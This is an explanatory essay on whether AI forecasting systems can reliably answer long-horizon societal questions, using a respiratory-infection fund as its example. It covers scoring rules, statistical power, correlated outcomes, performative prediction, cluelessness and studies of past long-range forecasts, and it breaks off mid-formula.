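# Can AI answer long-horizon questions about society reliably, and how could the answers be checked?

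## Long-horizon questions about society and how answers are scored

A long-horizon question is one whose answer depends on what happens ten or more years ahead. Many questions about society are long-horizon, such as what a pension reform will do to public debt by mid-century, whether a new voting system will outlast the party that introduced it, or how cheap gene editing will change medicine. Legislators, charities and voters have always had to act on some answer to such questions. They can now also ask an AI system, which returns an answer within minutes, often with a probability and a list of sources. But they have to act long before they can check that answer against the outcome.

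### Four questions about one project

In June 2026 a group of donors launched Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund against colds, influenza and other respiratory infections. The launch statement, Intercept's *Ending respiratory infections*, describes two kinds of product that the fund wants to bring about: "broad-spectrum preventatives", meaning shots, sprays or pills that protect against many respiratory viruses at once, and technologies that clean indoor air. Somebody who is wondering whether to support the project might ask:

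- Will respiratory infections in the United States halve by 2040?
- If a broad-spectrum preventative is on sale by 2035, will infections halve by 2040?
- How much more likely does Intercept's $500 million make a halving by 2040?
- Would it be better to spend the $500 million on this than on something else?

The question about 2040 with no "if" in it is a plain forecast, and it can resolve. Forecasters use "resolution" to mean both the point at which a question's answer becomes known and the answer itself. Resolution requires data and precise wording, such as whether half as many colds means half as many infections or half as many people who catch one in a given year. Metaculus, a website that collects users' probabilities for future events, specifies its questions in advance so everybody knows which outcomes count. Older long-range forecasts were often less precise. Muehlhauser (2019), in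 *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which didn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. A 1967 forecast of about 232 million Americans aged 14 and over by 2000 was precise enough, but researchers who later tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

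A conditional question is about how likely Y is if X is true. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* explains that users give one probability for the world in which a "parent" event happens and another for the world in which it does not. In the site's example, users put the chance that Alphabet's market value would be below $1 trillion by 2025 at 56% if the search engine Bing reached a 5% market share by March 2024. Only one of the two worlds comes about, so only one of the two forecasts can be scored. If no preventative is on sale by 2035, for example, the forecast for the world in which one was on sale can never be scored.

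The question about what the $500 million contributes is causal, meaning it is about how much bringing about X would change Y. Suppose a preventative is on sale in 2035. Intercept may have brought that about. Or another pandemic may have frightened governments into paying for the research, as COVID did for a while. In that case, people might also be ventilating their schools and staying at home when ill, and infections might fall for those reasons. The blogger Scott Alexander gives a political example in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). A forecaster might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning the presidency if the Democrats nominate her, and Gavin Newsom 50% if they nominate him, purely because her nomination would be a sign of an economic crisis that voters blame on the other party. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate under any given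 set of conditions.

Nobody can resolve a causal question about a single country, since that would take two histories, one with the fund and one without. Experiments can answer some causal questions where there are many towns or patients to assign at random. For a single country, Alexander suggests asking the AI for the causal answer anyway and accepting that there is "no ironclad way to grade" it. After reading his draft, the forecasting company FutureSearch added causal forecasts to its product, so customers can now buy answers that can't be scored against any outcome.

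Whether the money would do more good elsewhere is an evaluative question, but parts of it are forecasts, such as how many infections the products would prevent and with what side effects. Intercept itself mentions the risk that drugs which keep the immune system on alert might cause chronic inflammation. The rest is a value judgement, such as how many mild colds avoided are worth one malaria death avoided, which no event in 2040 could settle. Alexander would divide the work in this way, with the AI describing what the world might look like under each presidential candidate and the user deciding which world is better.

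### Three answers to the plain forecast

Alexander put the question about a halving by 2040 to FutureSearch's system, a language model inside a program that leads it through a long research process. The run took five minutes and cost $8. The system cited 212 sources and put the chance at 7%. It gave sensible reasons: more than 200 viruses cause colds; fifty years of vaccine efforts have failed; Intercept's own timetable leaves little time before 2040 for final trials, approval and mass adoption; and few people would keep using a nasal spray regularly against a mild illness. A rival system from the company Preseen gave 8.8%. Alexander also asked a human superforecaster, someone whose measured accuracy in forecasting tournaments was among the highest. She gave 5–10%, depending on how one read an ambiguity in the wording.

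The agreement shows that the 7% is not a glitch in one company's software, and that a careful person who looks into the matter arrives at about the same number. Before 2040, its value as further evidence depends on how independent the three forecasters were, which was probably not very. Companies usually build such systems on a well-known model such as ChatGPT or Claude, so the two products may share much of their training, and all three forecasters could read the same literature on failed vaccines. Forecasters also tend to start from the base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened before. Anyone who starts from fifty years without a cold vaccine is likely to arrive at a low probability, whether or not the next fourteen years resemble the last fifty.

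All three forecasts could be too low if AI speeds up drug development enormously in the 2030s. FutureSearch's explanation assumes this won't happen, describing a halving as an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". The explanation also warns that the United States has no routine count of colds across the population and that the pandemic distorted the baseline years, so infections could halve without anyone being able to demonstrate it.

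Alexander did not treat agreement between the two systems as decisive either. He asked both about a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, a cause his own movement had put money and energy into. They gave it probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. He concluded that such systems have not proved themselves on this kind of question. Their record is mostly on questions that resolve within months, where the best of them now roughly match the best humans. He may well be right, but anybody who dislikes a long-horizon answer could give the same reply, and he admits that it looks bad.

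### Scoring a probability

All these answers are probability forecasts, which state how likely an event is on a scale from 0 to 1. A single outcome can hardly refute such a forecast. If infections do halve, the forecaster who said 7% can point out that events with a 7% chance happen 7% of the time. Judging forecasts fairly requires many of them and a rule for scoring them.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur. Calibration is useful but not sufficient, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a papal election. A forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because one of the hundred becomes pope. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners,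 including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster is more useful, despite being less well calibrated on these hundred questions because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true.

The usual remedy is a score that rewards calibration and discrimination together. The most common one goes back to Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, a short paper by a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, averaged over all the questions. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Somebody who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. On the papal election the uniform forecaster scores 0.0099 and the better-informed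 one about 0.0085, so the Brier score puts them in the right order. (Brier's original version added up the gaps for both possible outcomes, which doubles every number.)

Brier's worry was that weather forecasters would play the system, choosing whatever forecast the scoring scheme favoured over the one they believed. His score removes the temptation. Take a forecaster who believes that rain is 70% likely:

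| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score if the rule were the plain gap, not squared |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by stating their true probability, whereas under the plain gap they do best by pretending to be certain. A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other statement does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which takes the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome and therefore has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake.

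Scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared directly, as Gneiting and Raftery also point out, because some things are easier to predict than others. A forecaster who knows only the correct base rate gets an average Brier score of 0.25 on events that happen half the time, and 0.0475 on events that happen one time in twenty. An AI system that scores 0.05 could be very skilled, or its testers may have asked it mainly about rare events such as earthquakes.

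If infections have not halved by 2040, the 7% forecast will score 0.005 and the 8.8% forecast 0.008. If they have halved, the scores will be 0.86 and 0.83. Either way, the two systems' scores will be close to each other and far from the score of someone who said 50%.

### How many questions a track record needs

Over a short track record, luck can put the worse forecaster ahead. The mathematician Niall MacKay won his department's prediction tournament for the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches, and in *Who has the best probabilities?*, MacKay (2025) calculates that he had probably been lucky. He compares a forecaster who gives 60% to events with a true probability of 50% with an imaginary rival who knows the true probabilities. The worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead after 100 questions, and about a 2% chance after 400.

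The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much feedback it takes to tell two real forecasters apart. Suppose their average Brier scores differ by 0.02, and the difference on any single question has a standard deviation of 0.15. That standard deviation is realistic, since by MacKay's formula it fits two forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 15 percentage points or a little more. Averaged over n independent questions, the difference has a standard error of 0.15/√n. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which would happen by chance alone about one time in twenty. Setting 1.96 × 0.15/√n equal to 0.02 gives n ≈ 216.

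Even with 216 questions, a true gap of 0.02 would show up as statistically significant only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires roughly 440 questions. Smaller gaps require far more. If the correct probability were always 7%, it would take about 3,100 independent questions for the expected gap between a forecaster who always said 7% and one who always said 8.8% to reach statistical significance.

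Real studies run into this limit. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) used 202 questions from a Metaculus tournament to test whether language models forecast better after exchanging views. Depending on the set-up, the smallest effect it had a four-in-five chance of detecting was between 0.023 and 0.061 on the logarithmic scale, which does not translate directly into Brier points. The largest change it observed was 0.022, smaller than any effect in that range.

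Researchers can improve tests of short-term forecasting by collecting more questions, which they now generate automatically. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) lists timely resolution among the primary qualities of a good test question, and long-horizon questions lack it by definition. Some long-horizon forecasts are nevertheless being collected. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a public benchmark that collects probabilities from AI systems and people at eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. Its ten-year forecasts from 2024 can't be scored until 2034, when the models that made them will be obsolete.

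### One history, few independent questions

Thousands of questions will resolve in 2034 or 2040, but their outcomes will not be independent, so waiting until then will provide less evidence about accuracy than the number of questions suggests. A pandemic, a war or a financial crisis affects employment, birth rates, election results and school attendance together. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an AI system that, in September 2024, forecasts American politics and economics for 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the presidential election, so a system that simply assumes one winner does either very well or very badly on a great many questions. If testers compare enough systems, the one with the best score may well have assumed a winner and been lucky.

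Medical researchers know the problem from trials that treat whole clinics instead of individual patients, because patients of one clinic resemble each other. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes*, give the standard correction. If each group has n members and any two members of a group correlate at r, the trial needs 1 + (n − 1)r times as many patients as it would if they were unrelated. Turned round, n correlated observations count as

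n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. Now treat everything that happens in one country over one decade as a single clinic. As an illustration, take 1,000 questions and a modest correlation of 0.05. The divisor is 1 + 999 × 0.05 = 50.95, and the thousand questions count as about 20.

Adding questions hardly helps, because the formula never gives more than 1/r. At r = 0.05, even a million questions count as only 20 independent ones. Getting the 216 in the earlier illustration from a single history would require a correlation below 0.005.

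The value 0.05 is an assumption. Lee and colleagues found correlations between 0.01 and 0.09 for clinical outcomes such as blood pressure in 40 Malaysian clinics, but correlations between forecasting questions may differ. A comparison of two forecasters also depends on the correlation between their score differences, which can be lower than the correlation between the events, because a shock cancels out when it surprises both forecasters equally. It does not cancel out if they had bet differently on it. The correlation cannot be estimated from a single history, because luck that improves one forecaster's score on every question would look the same as skill. AI researchers can measure such dependence in some cases, and have found it to be substantial. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on popular tests of language models, allowing for related questions can make the standard error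 more than three times as large, which is equivalent to discarding almost nine-tenths of the questions.

Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event decides the result. This is feasible for forecasts of a few months. For ten-year forecasts, each period takes a decade, so only eight fit between 1946 and 2025. Even if one decade had no bearing on the next, which is a generous assumption, eight periods with 20 effective questions each would give only 160. These could only test a forecaster that did not already know how those decades turned out.

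## How far ahead society can be predicted in principle

Nobody can check a forecast for 2040 before 2040, so it would help to know whether anybody could make a good one. Philosophers and scientists have given several general reasons for doubt, which apply to an AI system as much as to a human expert. None rules out long-horizon forecasting, but they affect some kinds of question far more than others. Better AI would weaken some of these reasons but not all.

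### Small errors that grow

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simple model of moving air in which two almost identical starting points led to completely different behaviour later on. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Suppose a forecaster measures the present with a small error δ, and the error grows exponentially at a rate λ, so that after t years it has become δ times e^(λt). The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches Δ, the largest error that the user can tolerate. This takes about

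T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

years. Because of the logarithm, better measurement buys surprisingly little time. If errors double every two years, λ is about 0.35 per year, and measuring the present a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/0.35, or about 20 years. Another 20 years would require another thousandfold improvement. If errors double every six months, the first thousandfold improvement adds only five years.

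Applying this to society is an analogy. Nobody has measured λ for a country, and there may be no such number. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* treats sensitive dependence in human societies as a possibility, not an established fact. Some small causes seem to have had large effects. In 1914 Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped near the assassin who shot him. But historians disagree about whether a European war would have broken out anyway. Many social disturbances also shrink instead of growing; for example, a town that loses its only bakery usually gets another one.

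Even in a chaotic system, averages can stay predictable long after single events have become unpredictable. One example is a sequence that starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x). Errors roughly double with each step, so somebody who knows the starting number to within a millionth will be off by 0.1 after about 17 steps, and to within a billionth after about 27. Yet the average over a thousand steps is close to 0.5 for almost any starting number, so a forecaster can predict it without knowing the starting number. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in Chicago on 15 July 2040, but it will almost certainly be warmer than on 15 January.

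Some averages in society can also be predicted even when the individual events can't. Actuaries can estimate how many of today's 40-year-olds will die before 2046 without knowing which ones, and that number matters a great deal for how a pension reform will affect public debt. Averaging doesn't help predict whether a voting system will outlast the party that introduced it, because that is a single event.

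Social averages are predictable only if individual deviations are largely independent and the underlying rules stay the same. A pandemic raises everybody's risk of death at once, so the deviations no longer cancel out. A drug that slows ageing would change the rules. In the arithmetic example, replacing the 4 with 3.5 raises the long-run average to about 0.65, and nobody could have predicted that change from the earlier steps.

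### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

New knowledge is the most obvious thing that changes the rules, and the philosopher Karl Popper thought it made the course of history unpredictable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he criticized "historicism", his word for theories such as Marxism that predict where history is heading. An article in Mises Wire, the online magazine of a free-market economics institute, sets out his argument in three steps: the growth of knowledge influences human history; nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods; so nobody can predict the future course of history.

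The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper argued for that step by saying that a person who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in ten years would already have made the discovery. This is persuasive about the content of a discovery, but forecasters often don't need to know the content. FutureSearch's system could give infections a 7% chance of halving without knowing how to make a nasal spray that works. In the 1990s, anyone who extrapolated the falling price of computing could foresee cheap, powerful computers without being able to design one. Discoveries of a kind that nobody has yet imagined are harder to forecast, because there is no trend to extrapolate and no obvious base rate.

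Popper didn't reject all social prediction. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes a passage from his preface in which he allows predictions that certain developments will occur under certain conditions. He rules out predicting historical developments only so far as they may be "influenced by the growth of our knowledge". By this standard, we can fairly safely forecast the number of 60-year-olds in 2046, but not how doctors will treat respiratory infections then.

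The argument also depends on who is forecasting. A chemistry teacher can predict what the pupils will find out this afternoon. An AI system that was ahead of human science could predict some human discoveries, but only by making them first, and people could then use them earlier than they otherwise would have. The system still could not predict what it, or a better system, would discover later. Greater capability therefore helps predict discoveries that are just out of human reach, but more capable AI may also speed up discovery, which would make the unforeseeable discoveries arrive sooner.

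### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Publishing a forecast about people can change what they do, whereas publishing a weather forecast doesn't change the weather. If donors read that Intercept has a 7% chance of success, some may decide not to give. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Some performative predictions are self-defeating. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that prompts drastic public health measures and then looks wrong because the measures worked.

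Other predictions fulfil themselves. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank judges that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Suppose that 4% of a group of borrowers would default if the bank predicted no risk, and that each percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by 0.6 points through higher interest. The bank starts by predicting 4%, and 6.4% default. It corrects its prediction to 6.4%, and 7.8% default. With further corrections, the prediction and the default rate both settle at 10%, because a prediction of 10% leads to an interest rate at which 10% of the borrowers default.

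Perdomo and colleagues call such a prediction performatively stable, which means that no other prediction would have fitted the resulting outcomes better. A bank that compared its predictions with its records would find nothing to correct. But the stable prediction isn't the most accurate one it could have made. Its expected Brier score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. If the bank had predicted 0% and charged interest accordingly, 4% would have defaulted and the score would have been 0.04. The performatively optimal prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss when each candidate is scored on the outcomes it would cause. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) prove in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that a stable prediction can even be the worst one available.

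A good forecasting score doesn't guarantee a good outcome. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) constructs an event whose true probability always stays within one percentage point of the published forecast. A forecaster who stays near 50% is almost perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, the worst expected score possible in this setting. A forecaster who announces either 0% or 100% scores 0.01, because the announcement almost determines the outcome. If the event is a bank run, announcing 0% prevents it and announcing 100% causes it, yet both forecasts get the same score. A proper scoring rule gives no reason to prefer either one, because the event has no true probability until the forecast is published.

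The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing them can make them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can influence the outcome and still be calibrated. Suppose publishing a probability p of an epidemic leads people to take precautions that bring the true probability to 0.9 − 0.8p. Publishing 90% would bring it down to 18%, but publishing 50% would bring it to 50%, so that forecast would be correct. As long as the true probability changes continuously with the published one, there is at least one probability that would be correct when published.

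Perdomo shows that forecasters can make calibrated predictions without knowing how people will react, even if people react abruptly once the forecast crosses a threshold. The method requires many rounds of publishing a prediction and observing what happens. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so getting within five percentage points takes roughly 400 rounds. A government that made ten-year forecasts, waiting for each to resolve before making the next, would need about 4,000 years. For long-horizon questions, the forecaster would instead have to understand in advance how people will react, or keep the forecast private.

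### Distant consequences

People often ask what a policy will lead to so they can choose the one with the best consequences. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we can't foresee most consequences of any action, so we are clueless about which action has the best consequences overall. Greaves's *Cluelessness* illustrates this with somebody who helps an old lady across the road. The help delays both of them by a few seconds, and they then delay everyone whose path they cross. A few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises an egg, so some couples conceive different children, who lead different lives.

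Greaves points out that the good and bad effects of all this probably don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, the total is typically about 8 units from zero after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000.

Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and thinks it makes no difference to what anyone should do. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping her might too, and we have no reason to think either is more likely. The two possibilities therefore cancel out when we compare expected values. Lenman rejects this step because it assumes a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours any of them. Applied without restriction, the principle gives contradictory results. A book of unknown colour would have a 50% chance of being red if the possibilities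 are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if each colour counts as a separate possibility. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be correct, because medical statistics could hardly do without one. This seems right for cases like the old lady's, where any story about the distant effects of helping could equally be told about not helping. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple and complex cases and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

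"Complex" cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves' main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Preventing a child's death affects the size of the population, directly and through later births, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign money for health care might also make citizens less likely to demand care from their own government. These arguments aren't matched by equally plausible opposites, so we can't deal with them by treating opposite effects as equally likely. Greaves sees the same problem in decisions about going to war or raising taxes to pay for schools, so many long-horizon questions about society have it too.

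One response is to hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen combines such ranges with a rule that an option is acceptable unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every probability assignment in the range. He concludes in *Maximal Cluelessness* that this makes the usual rankings of charities hard to defend. A commenter on *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum thread, objected that probabilities should always be precise and that similar arguments would apply to decisions about one's own interests. Greaves also observes that people choose jobs and degree courses under much the same conditions without being paralysed. That is a fair point about living with complex cluelessness, but it doesn't make estimates of the consequences more reliable.

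Tarsney models how quickly the predictable effects of an action fade. He assumes that the action makes some desirable state of the world more likely, and that this difference lasts until an event makes the action irrelevant. For a pension reform, the event might be a later government repealing it, or a crisis that would have forced the same reform anyway. If such events occur at a constant rate r per year, the probability that none has occurred after t years is e^(−rt). After 30 years, 74% of the expected difference remains if the rate is 1% per year, and 5% remains if it is 10%.

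Tarsney himself applies the model to the very distant future, starting a thousand years from now. He asks whether $1 million would do more good if it went towards preventing human extinction or towards public health in poor countries. On cautious assumptions, and provided that humans eventually settle other star systems, preventing extinction does more good only if r is below about 1 in 7,400 per year. If they stay on Earth, r has to be below about 1 in 83 million. Somewhat more generous assumptions about the benefits raise the limit for an Earth-bound humanity to about 1 in 170. The model gives little guidance about the distant future because this limit varies by a factor of about 500,000 and nobody knows r that far ahead. It is more useful over a few decades, because historians could estimate r by counting, for example, how often governments have repealed pension reforms.

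### How well 160 teams predicted the lives of children

These arguments leave open how much a forecaster can achieve with good data. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a large test of this, the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of American families with a child born around 2000. The data contained 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine through home visits and interviews with parents, children and teachers. From these data, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for each family when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job. The teams could train their models on the outcomes of half the families, and the organisers scored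 them on families whose outcomes they had kept secret.

The score, R², measures the share of squared error that a forecast removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. A perfect forecast scores 1, and predicting the average scores 0. The best submissions reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* cautions that R² values, like Brier scores, are hard to compare between common and rare events. For eviction, which about 6% of families in the training data had experienced, an R² of 0.05 improves the Brier score only from roughly 0.056 to 0.054.

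A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best submissions and better than many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or something close to it, measured at age nine.

The teams may have reached the limit of how well these outcomes can be predicted, or their methods and data may have been too weak. Two findings suggest that better methods would not have helped much. The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, although their methods varied widely, and nearly all the teams predicted the same families badly. But the data may still have been too weak, because all the teams learned from the same sample of about 2,100 families. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, point out that even if each variable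 had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 combinations. No sample could cover more than a tiny fraction of them.

To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, deliberately including many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best model had predicted. They distinguish learning error, which a better method or a larger sample could reduce, from irreducible error, which remains because people with identical data have different outcomes. The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error:

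- Bella's father died unexpectedly after she was nine. Her mother became depressed, and Bella fell behind at school.
- Charles spent the decisive term attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. The model predicted average grades of 3.15 on a scale up to 4, and he got 1.75.
- Lola had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school every morning, which the survey had not asked about. She got 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04.
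- Hennessey had chosen "not very close" to describe her relationship with her mother. This was the lowest answer available, and the reality was much worse.

"Irreducible" here means irreducible with the data at hand. A question about neighbours would have helped with Lola, and a finer scale would have helped with Hennessey, but no questionnaire completed by age nine could have recorded the death of Bella's father. The researchers also found no short list of extra questions that they thought would have greatly improved the predictions overall. This is probably the best evidence that somewhat more of the same data would not have raised the scores much.

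Different data might allow better predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study of British people born in 1958, found that language models working from essays could predict cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. The Challenge therefore doesn't establish how well life outcomes in general can be predicted, and Salganik and colleagues stress that predictability is likely to vary with the outcome, the data and the time between them.

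It is even weaker evidence about whether national averages can be predicted. Somebody who predicts the average grade for every child gets an R² of 0, but may know that average very accurately. Predicting a country's next constitutional crisis is more like predicting a single child's grades. Thousands of variables might matter, there are only about 200 countries to learn from, and the decisive event may not have happened yet.

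### What more intelligence, data or computation could change

More data would help most where the relevant facts already exist but nobody has recorded them, as with Lola's neighbour and, on a larger scale, many questions about how institutions work. It would help much less with processes in which errors grow exponentially. Data about the present also cannot include an accident that has not happened yet, although it can improve the estimate of how often such accidents occur.

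Meteorologists run their models many times from slightly different starting points to see how far the results diverge. With a trustworthy model of a society, researchers could use the same technique to find which features of the future are common to most runs and which depend on chance. More computation would make the probabilities more accurate, but the outcomes that depend on chance would remain uncertain.

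Greater intelligence could probably help the most. A more capable system might anticipate how people will react to a published forecast, foresee some discoveries, and work out how bednets affect birth rates. It might also slow how quickly effects fade in Tarsney's model. Tarsney attributes most of the problem to ignorance, because an agent who knew the true chances of every consequence could almost certainly find some action with lasting benefits. But no forecaster can know its own later discoveries in advance. Greater intelligence also cannot make a choice purely factual if several forecasts would each come true if published, or if the value of an outcome depends on whether a larger population is a good thing.

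None of this yields a number of years beyond which forecasting becomes impossible. For slow-moving averages the limit may be many decades away, while for some single events it may be a few months. Beyond that limit, even a perfect forecaster's probabilities would be close to the base rate. A reader therefore can't tell from FutureSearch's 7% alone whether it is nearly the best answer anyone could give in 2026 or far too low because the system missed something that a better one would have noticed.

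## How past forecasts of ten years and more turned out

Many forecasts for the year 2000 and later have now resolved, so their record could in principle show how far ahead people can forecast society. Muehlhauser investigated this record for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that makes long-range forecasts about its own grants. A new experiment would have taken at least ten years, so he searched for studies that had graded old forecasts. He found a few, and commissioned the researchers from one of the more transparent studies to grade more forecasts of ten years or longer. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much from either the existing studies or the new grading.

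### Why old forecasts teach so little

Past forecasts are hard to judge partly because of vague wording and missing data. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected that a central data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which the internet made this true depends on whether wide access means access for thousands, millions or billions of people.

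Even precise forecasts can be hard to judge, because few of the old forecasters stated probabilities. A forecaster who was right half the time was well calibrated if they were 50% confident in each prediction, but badly overconfident if they were 90% confident. Words like "likely" don't help much, since people use them for very different probabilities.

Most old exercises also lack a baseline, the score that a simple method would have achieved on the same questions. Without one, we can't tell whether an accurate forecaster had skill or predicted only obvious things. A baseline could come from what ordinary educated people expected at the time or from a straight-line extrapolation, but usually nobody recorded those expectations and there is no data series to extrapolate.

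Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much reason to aim for accuracy. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in the most prominent exercises later checked how the forecasts turned out, and the exercises rarely had people competing on the same questions. If one method did better than another, the studies usually couldn't show why, because nobody had randomly assigned forecasters to methods.

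Finally, the old exercises may not resemble the forecasts that people want now. Open Philanthropy's staff knew from later research that it is often best to start from a base rate, which forecasters in the 1960s may not have known. But researchers choose clearly defined questions, while grantmakers often have to forecast things that nobody has defined precisely. An AI system with today's data might likewise do better than the futurists of 1967, whose record was poor, but a good record on clearly defined questions wouldn't show that it can handle vague ones.

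### Nuclear weapons and borders

One study avoids several of these problems. In 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to a larger project on political forecasting, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people for probability forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years. The last 25-year questions resolved in 2022, and *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores.

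Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and back the claim with at least one verifiable test explosion. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a country's borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The researchers counted 15 participants as specialists on nuclear proliferation and nine as specialists on borders and secession. The others were highly educated generalists.

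Three countries on the nuclear list changed status: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases, including Sudan, Kosovo and Ukraine. The average Brier scores were as follows (lower is better):

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
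| Always giving the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Borders** | | | |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Always giving the base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The base-rate method is hard to beat because it uses the true frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists still had only half its error, mainly because they could distinguish the countries that would change from those that wouldn't. On average, they gave a probability of 72% to changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the generalists. When specialists gave a change a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists,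 so they weren't simply predicting change more often.

For example, one participant wrote in notes from 1997 that many states could build a nuclear bomb, but strong forces deterred most of them. The forecaster's exceptions were India and Pakistan, which were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and North Korea, which was "5 to 10 years away". North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb nine years later.

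The border specialists had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that researchers understand the engineering needed to build a nuclear bomb much better than the politics that changes borders. Accuracy also fell faster for borders, with the average Brier score rising by about 0.005 for each extra year, compared with 0.002 for nuclear weapons. By 25 years, the border forecasts were only slightly more accurate than predicting the base rate.

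The researchers extended these curves beyond the data. The forecasters' projected error on borders reaches 0.25 just after 50 years, and always answering 50% would give the same score. The nuclear specialists' projected error is still well below 0.25 after 100 years. These projections deserve little weight because they rest on three data points from one period of history. Scoring below 0.25 is also a weak test, since predicting no change scored 0.12 over 25 years.

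Long horizons also require some arithmetic that people tend to get wrong. If an event has probability f in each period and the periods are independent, the probability that it happens at least once in T periods is

1 − (1 − f)^T.

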